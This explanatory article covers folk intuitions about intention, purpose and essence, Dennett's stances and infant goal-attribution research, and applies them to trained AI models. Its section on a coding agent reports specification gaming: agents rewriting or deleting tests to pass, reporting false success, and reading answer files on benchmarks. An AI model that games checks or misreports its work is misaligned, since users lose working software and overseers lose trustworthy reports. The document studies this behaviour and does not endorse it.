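# Folk intuitions about intent, purpose and essence in trained AI systems

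## How trained models are made, and three ways to explain behaviour

Folk intuitions about artificial intelligence (AI) are the everyday assumptions people use to explain what an AI system does. Most are far older than computers. People read goals into behaviour, ask what an object is for, and suppose that a tiger has an inner nature that makes it a tiger. Early forms of these habits appear in young children, and adults keep them, including adults with technical training. The habits work fairly well on other people, tools and animals. Whether they also work on a system like ChatGPT depends partly on how companies make such systems, so this section describes that process first.

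These systems contain a *trained model*, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights rather than from rules that a person wrote. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights using data or reward.

### From weights to agents

The program is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that combine numbers and pass the result to the next layer. Each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and a large language model has billions of them. The weights start out random, and at that point the program produces gibberish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the next step as optimisation, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, to improve its performance.

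For a language model, a mistake is a poor guess about text. The training software takes a passage from a very large collection, covers everything after a certain point, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next *token*, which may be only a piece of a word). Then it looks up how much probability went to the word that really came next, and computes a penalty:

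penalty = −log p(actual next word, given the words before it)

If the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 gets a penalty of about 1.6 (using natural logarithms). A probability of 0.9 would give a penalty of about 0.1. The software works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would have reduced the penalty, then moves all the weights a tiny step in those directions. This stage, called *pre-training*, consists of repeating that procedure over an enormous number of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

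Guessing the next word well requires things like grammar, facts, and some sense of how a proof or a computer program continues, none of which programmers enter by hand. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. The experiment shows that training can give a model structure that no programmer put there, though Freire and colleagues caution that such structure does not settle whether a model understands anything in the human sense.

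After pre-training, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. *Post-training* is the later training, on examples, ratings or task rewards, that turns this text predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers may train the model further on selected examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, something scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may reflect human preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. The "reward" is only a number used to calculate the weight changes. Post-training also produces the *persona*, the stable character that a language model presents in conversation.

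After that, developers build a product around the model. One part is the *system prompt*, a text that the model processes before the user's message. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change behaviour a great deal, because everything the model produces continues from it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a typical system prompt, which assigns GLM-5, a general language model, the role of auditing other agents' code, lists the kinds of edit that count as illegitimate, and specifies the form of the answer. With a different system prompt, the same model could answer customers' questions at a shop's help desk.

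The other part is tools. The model can produce text that requests an action, such as opening a file or running a program. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. With enough rounds of this, the model and software together can work through a long task with little supervision, and people call the combination an *agent*.

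Developers choose the data, the network's layout, the objective, the rewards and the system prompt. They also test the model and retrain it when they dislike the results, which gives them real influence over its behaviour. Some write long documents about the conduct they want, but these documents affect the weights only through the examples and scores that developers derive from them. Nobody writes a rule stating what the trained model will do in a given situation.

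### Intention, purpose and essence

Everyday explanations of behaviour often run together an intention, a purpose and an essence.

An *intention* belongs to whoever acts. If Anna opens a window intending to cool the room, she wants the room cooler, believes that opening the window will cool it, and opens it for that reason. If the window opens because her sleeve catches the latch, there is no intention.

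A *purpose* is what a thing is for. A thing can have a purpose without wanting anything, as the latch does. Its purpose can come from its maker or its user, and the two purposes may differ. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) repeats the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of somebody who buys an old-fashioned iron to use as a doorstop.

An *essence* is a hidden nature that supposedly makes a thing what it is and survives outward changes. *Psychological essentialism* is the belief in such natures, which psychologists can study without holding that essences exist. Nettle, in *Innateness is for animals*, examines the related everyday idea that a capacity is innate. This idea combines fixity (the capacity develops in the same way whatever the circumstances) with typicality (all members of the kind have it). People who think this way expect a tiger to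 eat meat however its keepers raise it.

The same bark from a guard dog can be explained in three very different ways. The owner keeps the dog to protect the yard, which is a purpose. The dog wants to get at the postman, which is an intention. A neighbour who says "that breed is vicious" is appealing to an essence.

How people explain a behaviour depends on what they think they are looking at. Nettle asked 200 British adults to imagine moving somewhere new and noticing an individual who was, for instance, good at finding wild fruits. Some participants read that the individual was a person and others that it was an animal. The odds of calling the capacity innate were about five times higher for the animal, and participants also more often judged the animal's behaviour fixed and typical of its kind. Nearly everyone in both groups, however, agreed that the individual liked the fruits (or, in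 other versions, disliked the noise or sunlight it avoided). Attributing a fixed nature to the animal did not stop participants from also attributing likes and dislikes to it, so there is no reason to expect people to settle on a single kind of explanation for a machine either.

### Dennett's three stances

Philosophers have a standard way of sorting such explanations. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the next move of a chess-playing computer.

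Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts a machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle this would predict every move, but in practice there are far too many variables. People therefore keep the physical stance for breakdowns, where it works very well, as when a computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in. It is also the only stance from which one can foresee a malfunction.

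In the *design stance*, we predict what a machine will do from how it is meant to function, without considering what it is made of. Someone who knows a chess program can work out its reply to any move by following its instructions. We can likewise predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin. These predictions work well when the machine is operating normally and fail when a part breaks.

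A player taking the *intentional stance* credits the program with goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and with information about the board, and asks which move would be most rational given both. This requires no knowledge of circuits or code. Because the prediction assumes a good move, it fails when a weakness in the design leads the program to make a poor one. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that players therefore had to treat them "rather like an intelligent human opponent".

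On his account a person can switch stances at will, taking the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. The choice is practical. Whether the program "really" has beliefs makes no difference to the calculation, and he considered worries on that score misplaced. (Whether trained models have goals in some stronger sense is a further question.)

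The design stance is harder to apply to a trained model than to a chess program. People wrote the chess programs of 1971 and gave each part a job, but a trained model's weights come with no description of what each one does. We can still ask what the model as a whole is for, and a distinction from Vermaas and colleagues helps here. They argue that Dennett's design stance is two stances. In the *teleological design stance*, one assigns functions to a thing and its parts without referring to a designer. In the *intentional designer stance*, one also attributes beliefs and goals to a designer, and explains the thing by what that designer was trying to achieve. The two stances usually give the same answer for a radio, but they can give different answers for a trained model, because the behaviour that training rewarded may not be the behaviour the developers had in mind.

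No stance in this scheme corresponds to explanation by essence. The physical stance also concerns the inside of the thing, but its predictions require details, such as the state of a particular wire or its voltage, and change when those details do. Someone who explains behaviour by an inner nature usually has no such details and expects the nature to stay the same.

### The agent that edits its tests

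Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to a program that calculates delivery dates and gets leap years wrong. The program has a test suite, a set of short checks that run it on various inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Three checks fail, and the agent's instruction is to make the test suite pass. It reads the code, makes two changes that do not help, then opens the test file and rewrites the three checks so that they accept the wrong dates. The suite now passes and the agent reports that the task is complete, although the program still gets 29 February wrong.

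The company is invented, but the behaviour is common enough to have a name. Researchers call it *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*, which means meeting the letter of a task or reward in a way its designers did not want. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures it by altering the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description, for example by changing an expected result from 2 to 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the description where the two conflicted and not to modify the tests. A correct program must then fail, so any pass means that the agent broke the instructions somehow. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a comparable set of short, self-contained problems. The researchers call the pass rate a "cheating rate", but one cannot infer a state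 of mind from it.

Those models date from 2025. More recently, in *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to get the answer, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent removed a failing test and then said it had converted the tests. Around 2% of the 8,600 sessions in that study contained severe cases of misreported success.

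### Three everyday explanations

**"It wanted to cheat"** attributes an intention to the agent, and comes from the habit of inferring a mind behind behaviour. This explanation is hard to resist when reading some transcripts. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ran a test called CheatBench in which models could access a file containing the finished answer. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, one of Anthropic's Opus models failed seven times to design a protein, wrote that it ought not to look at or copy another agent's results, and then read the file.

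The explanation has some predictive value. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, some agents still passed by other means, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it. Anyone who had asked what a determined cheat would do next could have predicted this. But the wish to cheat may be the wrong wish to attribute. When the same researchers gave agents a phrase to submit if the task contained an error, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. That drop fits a goal of ending the task much better than it fits a wish to cheat. The phrase made much less difference with Claude Opus 4.1, so even the improved guess does not fit both models equally well.

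**"Someone programmed it wrongly."** People often explain a made thing by what its maker meant it to do, and treat a departure from that purpose as the maker's error. This explanation attributes any intention to an engineer. Taken literally, it is wrong, because there is no faulty line of code that says "edit the tests". People did choose the reward, though, and *SpecBench* (2026) notes that if the only feedback is whether the tests pass, an agent can satisfy the tests without giving the developer what they wanted.

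Gui holds that the behaviour is a shortcut models learn from training tasks that leak their answers. Finding that models keep looking for the answer does not by itself show where the habit came from. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, and the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily. So the error, where there is one, can lie in a task or a scoring rule, and it can cause harm without anyone having wanted or written the behaviour.

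**"That is what it really is."** On this essentialist view, the edited tests reveal the agent's true nature, and the polite persona is a cover. That nature should then show itself in every situation, but the measurements mostly show behaviour changing with the situation. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by rewording the instructions. All the versions forbade changing the tests, and the strictest also told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed. On CheatBench, 24tv.ua reports, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of game tasks and in 100% of tasks involving complex reports and knowledge questions. "Cheated" is a little strong, since nobody had expressly forbidden the models to use the answer file. According to Astral Codex Ten, even Hacker Opus did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking,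 benchmarks or grading, unless the researchers presented the situation as a graded task.

Models differ from one another in ways that are not just noise. Among the runs that passed one set of impossible tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 spread their runs over four methods. Rewording the instructions also does not always help as dramatically. With o3, the strictest instructions still left a rate of 33%. A model can therefore have a real and fairly stubborn tendency under certain conditions, but the figures do not show that a fixed nature underlies its behaviour in all conditions.

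## How people infer goals from movement and speech

Someone who says that the coding agent "wanted to cheat" has inferred a wish they can't observe from the edited test file. People make such inferences so fast that it feels like seeing rather than reasoning. For about eighty years, psychologists have studied which cues trigger these inferences, and they have found that surprisingly little is needed.

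### Moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduates, all women, a silent film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. All but one of the students described the shapes as living things, mostly people (in two cases birds), and 19 wrote a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The one student who described the film in geometric terms called the large triangle "he" by the end.

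A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Of these, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc had gone into the "house" for protection or out of fear. But questions like "Why did the two triangles fight?" gave away part of the answer, so the first group's reports, made without such help, are better evidence that people see characters without prompting.

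A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied far more. The order of events therefore seems to strongly affect which goals people attribute. Heider and Simmel traced several attributions to particular movements. For example, viewers took the small triangle and the disc for allies because they enter and leave together.

The result has held up with other films. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes a later test with 32 new videos and 66 participants, who also wrote about the shapes as social characters without being told to. In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) used animations of two dots, one programmed to chase the other, and varied how directly the chaser headed for its target over seven levels. The more direct the path, the more participants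 saw a chase, and most people's ratings followed an S-shaped curve. The curves differed between people, but each person's curve was fairly stable when they came back about two months later. Participants had read that the dots stood for children in a park, which probably made them readier to see a chase at every level, but this can't explain why the ratings changed with the path.

Describing the triangle's movement in terms of goals isn't necessarily a mistake, because it compresses a lot of movement into a few words, which is useful whether or not the triangle has any goals. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own list of the film's scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

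### Infants watching a hand

Adults might have learned to read shapes this way from cartoons, but infants have had much less opportunity to do so. Infants can't describe what they saw, so researchers measure how long they look. An experimenter repeats an event until the infant gets bored and looks away sooner (*habituation*), then changes something. If the infant looks longer at one change than at another, researchers infer that the first change was more surprising.

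*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes how Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998. Infants of six and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for and grasp one of two objects. The experimenter then swapped the objects' positions, and the hand either went to the old place and grasped the other object or went to the new place and grasped the same object. Infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other object, even though it followed the familiar path. They had apparently paid more attention to which object the hand was reaching for than to where it went.

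Younger infants can infer the goal of a direct reach for an object, but they have trouble when an action is only a step towards something else. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports that when an actor opens a box with a toy inside, older infants, but not younger ones, infer that the actor is trying to get the toy.

Researchers disagree about where the ability comes from. Infants of about three months cannot yet grasp things, but Velcro-covered "sticky mittens" let them pick up toys. In some studies, infants expected other people's reaches to be for particular objects only after this practice, which suggests that we learn about goals from having them ourselves. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) disputes that view. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reanalyzes the original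 data from eight papers, with 650 infants who could not yet reach. The results differed most according to whether the action infants saw had a visible effect on contact and whether it gave unambiguous evidence of the actor's goal. Infants' own experience may still help, but it doesn't seem to be the main requirement.

### The shortest way round

Infants may know about hands, which are familiar, without knowing about goals in general. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues used animated balls instead. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a student thesis that reviews this work, describes the first experiment, from 1995. Twelve-month-olds watched a small ball approach a barrier, jump over it and touch a larger ball. Then the barrier was removed. In one test film the small ball made the same jump, and in the other it rolled straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even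 though they had already seen that movement many times. A second group had first watched the ball jump while the barrier stood behind it and blocked nothing. These infants looked about equally at both films. Infants seem to expect a thing to take an efficient route to its goal, but to drop that expectation once the thing has behaved inefficiently.

The ball doesn't need to look alive for infants to expect it to take the short route. In a later version, nine- and twelve-month-olds still expected this when they could not tell whether the ball moved by itself or something had thrown it. Wik also describes a study of 6.5-month-olds, who attributed a goal to a moving box once they had seen it go round an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. An earlier experiment with a box had found no such effect at that age, and Csibra suggested that the varied route made the difference.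 When something takes different routes to the same place, its destination explains its movement better than any particular route does.

Gergely and Csibra came to think that an infant can expect this without attributing beliefs or desires to the ball. On their account, the infant relates an action, an end state and an obstacle, and assumes that the action is an efficient way to reach the end state given the obstacle. They called this the *teleological stance*. It applies to actions, unlike the teleological design stance of Vermaas and colleagues, which assigns functions to objects and their parts. Others think that infants already attribute intentions in a simple form. Looking times cannot easily separate the two accounts, since both predict that infants will look longer at the pointless jump. There is therefore good evidence that infants attribute goals to moving balls if a goal can be just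 the end state of an action, but much weaker evidence if a goal has to be something in a mind.

The effects are modest but real. Wik combined 15 papers on efficient action, with 1,020 infants, and found an average difference of 0.43 standard deviations, compared with roughly zero in the control conditions. There were signs of publication bias, so journals may have published successful experiments more readily than failures. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) is a wider analysis of 76 studies and 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. It combines studies of goals and efficiency with studies of physics, in which, for instance, a ball rolls off a ledge and hangs in the air. Infants looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Correcting for publication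 bias reduced this to between 0.17 and 0.23. The size of the effect did not clearly differ between the physics studies and the studies of agents.

Critics have long suspected that infants in these experiments respond only to what looks new. Kunin and colleagues tested this by measuring responses to visually new events and to unexpected events in the same studies. Infants who got bored faster in the first phase later looked more at the visually new events but not more at the unexpected ones, so the two responses are probably different. The efficient-route result also holds online. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* compares infants tested in a laboratory with infants tested online, and both groups looked longer at the needless jump (about 16 seconds against 11 in the laboratory, and 20 against 14 online).

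### A furry box that beeps

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most relevant to chatbots, which interact mainly through language. Infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult take turns "talking" with a box covered in brown fur. The adult spoke ordinary English-style sentences, and the box answered in beeps that rose and fell a little like speech. When the box then turned left or right, the infants looked the same way, as they would follow a person's gaze, even though the box had no eyes. Infants do not usually do this with inanimate objects.

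Taking turns is a form of *contingency*, which means that what one party does depends on what the other has just done. A motion-activated light is contingent too. Reinecke and colleagues conclude from this and related studies that the infants needed more than contingency. Infants relied more on conversation than on other kinds of contingent response, the object's resemblance to an animal, or its ability to move by itself.

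Conversation also affects how infants combine what they hear. Mascaro and Kovács (2026), in *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, had adults point to where a toy was hidden while 15-month-olds watched. If two adults pointed to two different places, the infants favoured neither. If one adult pointed first to one place and then to the other, they followed the second gesture, as though the adult had changed her mind. Infants seem to assume that one speaker has one view at a time. The same researchers found something similar with actions in nine-month-olds, who were readier to expect two people behind a screen if one visible hand had stopped the other from getting a toy block. (That experiment had only 16 infants in each group, and its result was just inside the usual threshold for significance.)

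A language model gives far stronger cues than the box. It answers in words, keeps to the subject, uses "I", and responds to exactly what the user wrote. If one-year-olds follow the "gaze" of a beeping box, it is unsurprising that adults treat a chatbot as somebody. These experiments show how people perceive the box and are not evidence that it had a mind.

### Working backwards from the action

The different cues have something in common, and a little probability theory brings it out. Planning runs from a goal to an action. Someone who wants the toy, and sees a barrier in the way, works out that she should reach over it. An observer has the action and must work back to the goal. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called this *inverse planning* and used Bayes' rule to describe it:

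P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is what the observer wants to know, how likely the goal is now that she has seen the action. The first term on the right is how likely the action would be if the agent had that goal. The last term, the *prior*, is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for every goal she is considering, then scales the results so they add up to one.

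The middle term includes the assumption that agents act efficiently. An agent that wants to reach the large ball will probably jump if there is a barrier and probably roll if there isn't. A jump with no barrier is therefore unlikely given that goal, and infants look longer at it.

The formula also helps explain why infants may not show the effect in Woodward's experiment when the hand has only one object to reach for in the first phase. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* discusses two explanations, one of which is that a reach without alternatives isn't selective. A person will probably reach for the only toy on the table whether they love that toy or just like toys in general. The reach is about equally likely on both hypotheses, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

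Bayes' rule describes what an ideal observer would conclude, but this doesn't imply that people, let alone babies, multiply probabilities. The rule still helps locate errors, because an observer can be wrong about the prior or about how likely the action was.

### When the prior does most of the work

Hurried observers have little time to examine an action, so we would expect them to fall back on their prior assumptions. Evelyn Rosset's 2008 experiments fit this. She gave adults short sentences about acts that might be deliberate or accidental, such as somebody breaking a thing, and asked whether the person had done them on purpose. People who had to answer quickly said "on purpose" more often than people with more time. Rosset proposed that we assume intention by default, a tendency known as the *intentionality bias*, and that it takes extra effort to see something as an accident.

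Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow challenged Rosset's account in 2012, arguing that people are no more likely to infer that an action was intentional than that it was unintentional. Freire and colleagues point out that an active verb such as "says" tends to present its subject as an intentional agent, and "broke" may do the same in "he broke the vase". If so, part of the effect Rosset found would come from the wording of her sentences rather than from a general default. Separately, judgments of intention also depend on whether the outcome was harmful. Rosset's sentences were also about people, who do most things on purpose. The same default could work poorly for software, but her experiments did not test that.

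Marc Andersen's group directly manipulated people's prior expectations in a virtual reality experiment described by Reinecke and colleagues. Participants looked for other beings in a simulated forest. Some had been led to believe that the chance of meeting one was 5%, others 95%. The forest was always empty. People reported more beings in mist than in clear conditions, but their prior expectations made a bigger difference.

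A popular explanation for why people's prior for agents is so high is evolutionary. When a rustle in the grass might be a lion, fleeing from a false alarm wastes a little energy, but ignoring a real lion can be fatal, so natural selection would favour people who quickly assume an agent is there. The argument is plausible but hard to test, and it explains a false alarm about a lion better than it explains why people see an agent in a chatbot during an hour-long conversation, when they have time to check.

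Questioning a model to check whether it has a mind can sometimes strengthen a mistaken belief that it does. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In one of his questions, he told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know this. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that such questions may have confirmed what he already believed. A language model continues the text it is given, so a user who starts with a strong expectation can easily receive an answer that fits that expectation.

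### What "I want to help you" is worth

The inference is most likely to fail when it is based on speech. Suppose a speaker says "I want to help you," and we want to know whether the speaker has a lasting wish to help us.

Before hearing anything, we put the probability of such a wish at 0.1. A speaker who has the wish says the sentence with probability 0.9. A speaker without it rarely bothers, and says it with probability 0.05. To find the new probability, we take the cases in which a speaker has the wish and says the sentence, and divide them by all the cases in which someone says it:

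P(wish | sentence) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

The last 0.9 in the denominator is the prior probability that there is no wish, 1 − 0.1. One sentence has raised the probability of a wish from 10% to 67%, and given these numbers, that increase is justified.

Now suppose that the speaker is a model trained on human text. People who want to help have written a huge number of sentences like this one, and pre-training makes the model likely to continue text as they would. Post-training may then reward it for sounding helpful. So the model produces the sentence with probability 0.9 whether or not it has anything we would call a lasting wish:

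P(wish | sentence) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1

The probability hasn't changed, because an action that is equally likely either way carries no information. The same was true of the hand and the single toy. The sentence doesn't count against the wish either. Someone who started at 0.5 would still be at 0.5, so the calculation cannot refute a person who had other reasons for thinking that the model has the wish.

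The 0.9 on both sides is an assumption, and the true values may differ. If the training that produces the sentence also tends to produce a stable habit of helping, models that say it may be slightly more likely to have the habit, and the sentence would be weak evidence of it. The error is applying the 0.05, which we learned from people, to something that came about in a completely different way.

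*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) gives a history of that mistake. While human social abilities were evolving, every fluent, responsive speaker was a living body with something at stake. Writing, puppets and recorded voices weakened the link between speech and a living body, but there was always a person behind them, and none could keep up a conversation on its own. In the terms used here, the probability of hearing sustained, sensible conversation from something that was not alive was practically zero, so nobody needed to consider that possibility before language models, the first common exception.

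Macrine also predicts that people's responses will depend on how humanlike the signals are, regardless of what they believe about the system. This is a theory paper, and the prediction still needs testing. If it is right, a user could do the sum above correctly and still feel that the chatbot cares. Freire and colleagues call this gap between a strong impression and weak evidence *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

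### Why longer behaviour can still count

Some of a model's behaviour may still be evidence of its goals. The sentence wasn't, because it was equally likely under both hypotheses, but other behaviour may be more likely under one than the other.

Freire and colleagues report that Descartes, writing in the seventeenth century, accepted that a machine might utter particular words when something set it off, but thought that no machine could arrange words appropriately across the endlessly varied situations that people can handle. He underestimated what machines could do, but he was right that varied situations are a harder test than any single remark, because a fixed trick that works in one situation will usually fail in another.

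Another example with invented numbers shows how the evidence builds up. We put a model into ten quite different situations where it can help, but the easy or obvious response is something else. In one, for example, the user might have misunderstood the problem, and helping means saying so. A model with a lasting tendency to help does so with probability 0.9 in each situation, while a model that has only picked up helpful phrases happens to help with probability 0.6. One success favours the lasting tendency by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, but ten successes favour it by 1.5^10, or about 58. Starting again from a prior of 0.1, the probability that the model has the lasting tendency rises to about 0.87.

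Failures are evidence too. If the model helps in nine situations but not in the tenth, that failure is four times as likely without the tendency as with it (0.4 against 0.1), and the probability that the model has the tendency drops to about 0.52. The friendly sentence can't change this probability, because the model would say it with or without the tendency. Hearing it ten times doesn't help, since each repetition multiplies the odds by 1.

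The calculation treats the ten situations as independent. If they are all variations on a task from the model's training data, a single memorised solution could work in all of them, and we would have one observation instead of ten. For the same reason, infants learned more from the box that went round obstacles on both sides than from a box that kept repeating one route.

People are likely to judge a model's goals carelessly because they expect one speaker to have one consistent set of goals, an assumption that Mascaro and Kovács found in infants. After a few helpful answers, they infer the rest of its goals. This usually works with a person, but a model's consistency needs to be measured, since rewording its instructions can be enough to change what it does. A long conversation doesn't guarantee consistency either. According to Freire and colleagues, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and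 Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent fades quickly with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, but persists with modern models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that even a model that stays consistent might only be producing a better illusion.

Their second point is fair, and more of the same conversation won't settle it. A situation in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour can help. Zhong and colleagues created one by giving their coding agents a phrase for reporting a faulty task. An agent that is only trying to finish should use the phrase, while one determined to cheat should not.

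## Explaining an AI system by what it was made for

We infer goals for things that act, such as a hand, a ball or a coding agent. When somebody has made a thing, we can also ask what it is for, and we usually answer by thinking about what the maker intended. Someone who finds an odd steel gadget in a kitchen drawer wonders what the manufacturer had in mind. Once she learns that it pits cherries, she understands why it has a spike, a spring and a little cup. A *teleological explanation* like this accounts for why a thing exists or behaves as it does by what it is for.

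People naturally reason the same way about software. A calculator program adds numbers because a programmer wanted it to, and if it gets a sum wrong, a programmer probably made a mistake. With a trained model, this reasoning works for some questions and fails for others, because people made the model but didn't write its behaviour.

### From the maker to the function

The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that the maker's intention determines what kind of thing an object is. On his account, something is a chair if somebody successfully made it intending it to be a chair. A tree stump isn't one, however many people sit on it. Some people seem to go further and treat a thing's purpose as its hidden essence, a belief known as teleological essentialism. Vermaas and colleagues use the word *tools* for things we explain through the beliefs and goals of a designer, and *instruments* for things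 we explain by their functions alone.

Children start early to reason about objects by what they were made for. In one experiment that Kelemen reviews in *Are Children "Intuitive Theists"?*, researchers pointed out to three-year-olds that two objects had the same shape, then told them that the objects had different intended functions. The children stopped grouping the objects by shape and grouped them by function instead. Telling children only what the objects could be used for did not have this effect.

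Researchers in Kelemen's laboratory told four- and five-year-olds about invented objects designed for one job, such as squeezing lemons, but later used by a new owner for another, such as picking up snails. At this age, children increasingly judge what an object is for by its designer's purpose. Kelemen (1999) found that children and adults mostly take an object's function to be the activity its designer intended. Most people would therefore say that an iron used to hold a door open is still for ironing.

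### Purposes in nature

Children also see purposes in things nobody made. According to Kelemen, American four- and five-year-olds think it sensible to ask what a lion is for ("to go in the zoo") or what a cloud is for ("for raining"). When researchers suggested that raining might be just something a cloud does and not what it is made for, the children did not accept this. Kelemen (1999) calls this tendency *promiscuous* because it extends beyond the tools and body parts for which adults accept such explanations.

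Seven- and eight-year-olds reason similarly about rocks. When asked why some prehistoric rocks were pointy, children could choose a physical cause (bits of stuff piled up for a long time) or a function (animals could scratch themselves on the points when they itched). Unlike adults, they preferred the function. In a follow-up, Kelemen (1999) explained to the children how such rocks form before asking. Only the fourth graders changed their preferences. Since American children begin to lose the bias at about nine or ten anyway, the explanation may have helped only those who were already close to giving it up.

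The evidence that children learn to explain nature by purpose from their parents or from religion is poor. Parents mostly answer children's questions about nature with causes, and British children show much the same pattern as American ones, although religion is far less prominent in Britain. Kelemen suggests instead that the habit grows out of the infant's ability to attribute goals to agents. Infants first see objects as means to somebody's goal, as when a hand reaches for a cup. Later they see the goal as belonging to the object, so the cup is "for" drinking. Once they understand that people make things, they suppose that somebody made the cup for that purpose. Children who don't know where clouds come from apply the same reasoning to clouds.

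This is a hypothesis about how a habit develops, and the studies she reviews are consistent with it but don't prove it. Some psychologists, such as Frank Keil, think that young children are more selective about where they see purposes. On a more charitable reading, a child who says "clouds are for raining" is describing how things in nature depend on one another and has no designer in mind. An experiment that only records whether children accept the sentence can't show which reading is correct.

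### Adults with three seconds to answer

Educated adults don't usually say that rocks are pointy so that itchy animals can scratch themselves. They may have stopped thinking this way, or they may still think this way but suppress it. If they suppress it, such explanations should reappear when they are rushed.

In *The human function compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge whether a series of statements were good explanations. Some had 3.2 seconds per statement, some had five, and some had no limit. The hurried students accepted more unwarranted purpose explanations, but did no worse on control statements, which included false physical explanations such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". The time limits were somewhat loose, because the statements appeared on an overhead screen and students ticked boxes on paper, so they could answer after a statement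 had gone.

*Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), by Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston, extended the test to people who explicitly reject such explanations in their work. Time pressure changed the scientists' accuracy by 14 percentage points on purpose statements but only 3 on control statements. Rottman's group later found corresponding differences of 14 and 6 points among Chinese adults. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) take the results with speeded answers as evidence that purpose explanations may require less mental effort than others, although one of their own experiments did not fit the usual pattern.

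Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that people explain things by their purpose by default, and that scientific training suppresses this tendency without removing it. Roberts's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Teleological beliefs about biological and nonbiological natural entities*, gives reasons to doubt this. In one experiment, 273 adults judged 98 statements online, either at their own pace or with 3.2 seconds for each. Among those who met the inclusion criteria, time pressure raised acceptance of purpose statements from 38% to 55%. But it also raised acceptance of plainly false statements, such as that pebbles have rounded edges because they are little, from about 5% to 14%.

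In percentage points, the rise was about twice as large for purpose statements as for plain falsehoods, which seems to support Kelemen. But people's answers to purpose statements vary much more, and measured against that spread, the rise was larger for the plain falsehoods (1.03 standard deviations against 0.79). Neither comparison is obviously the right one. Hardly anyone with time to think accepts the plain falsehoods, so there is very little spread to measure against. The two groups are also harder to compare because the experiment dropped 62 of the 162 hurried participants for missing too many answers or getting too many control statements wrong, but only 11 of the 111 who had no time limit.

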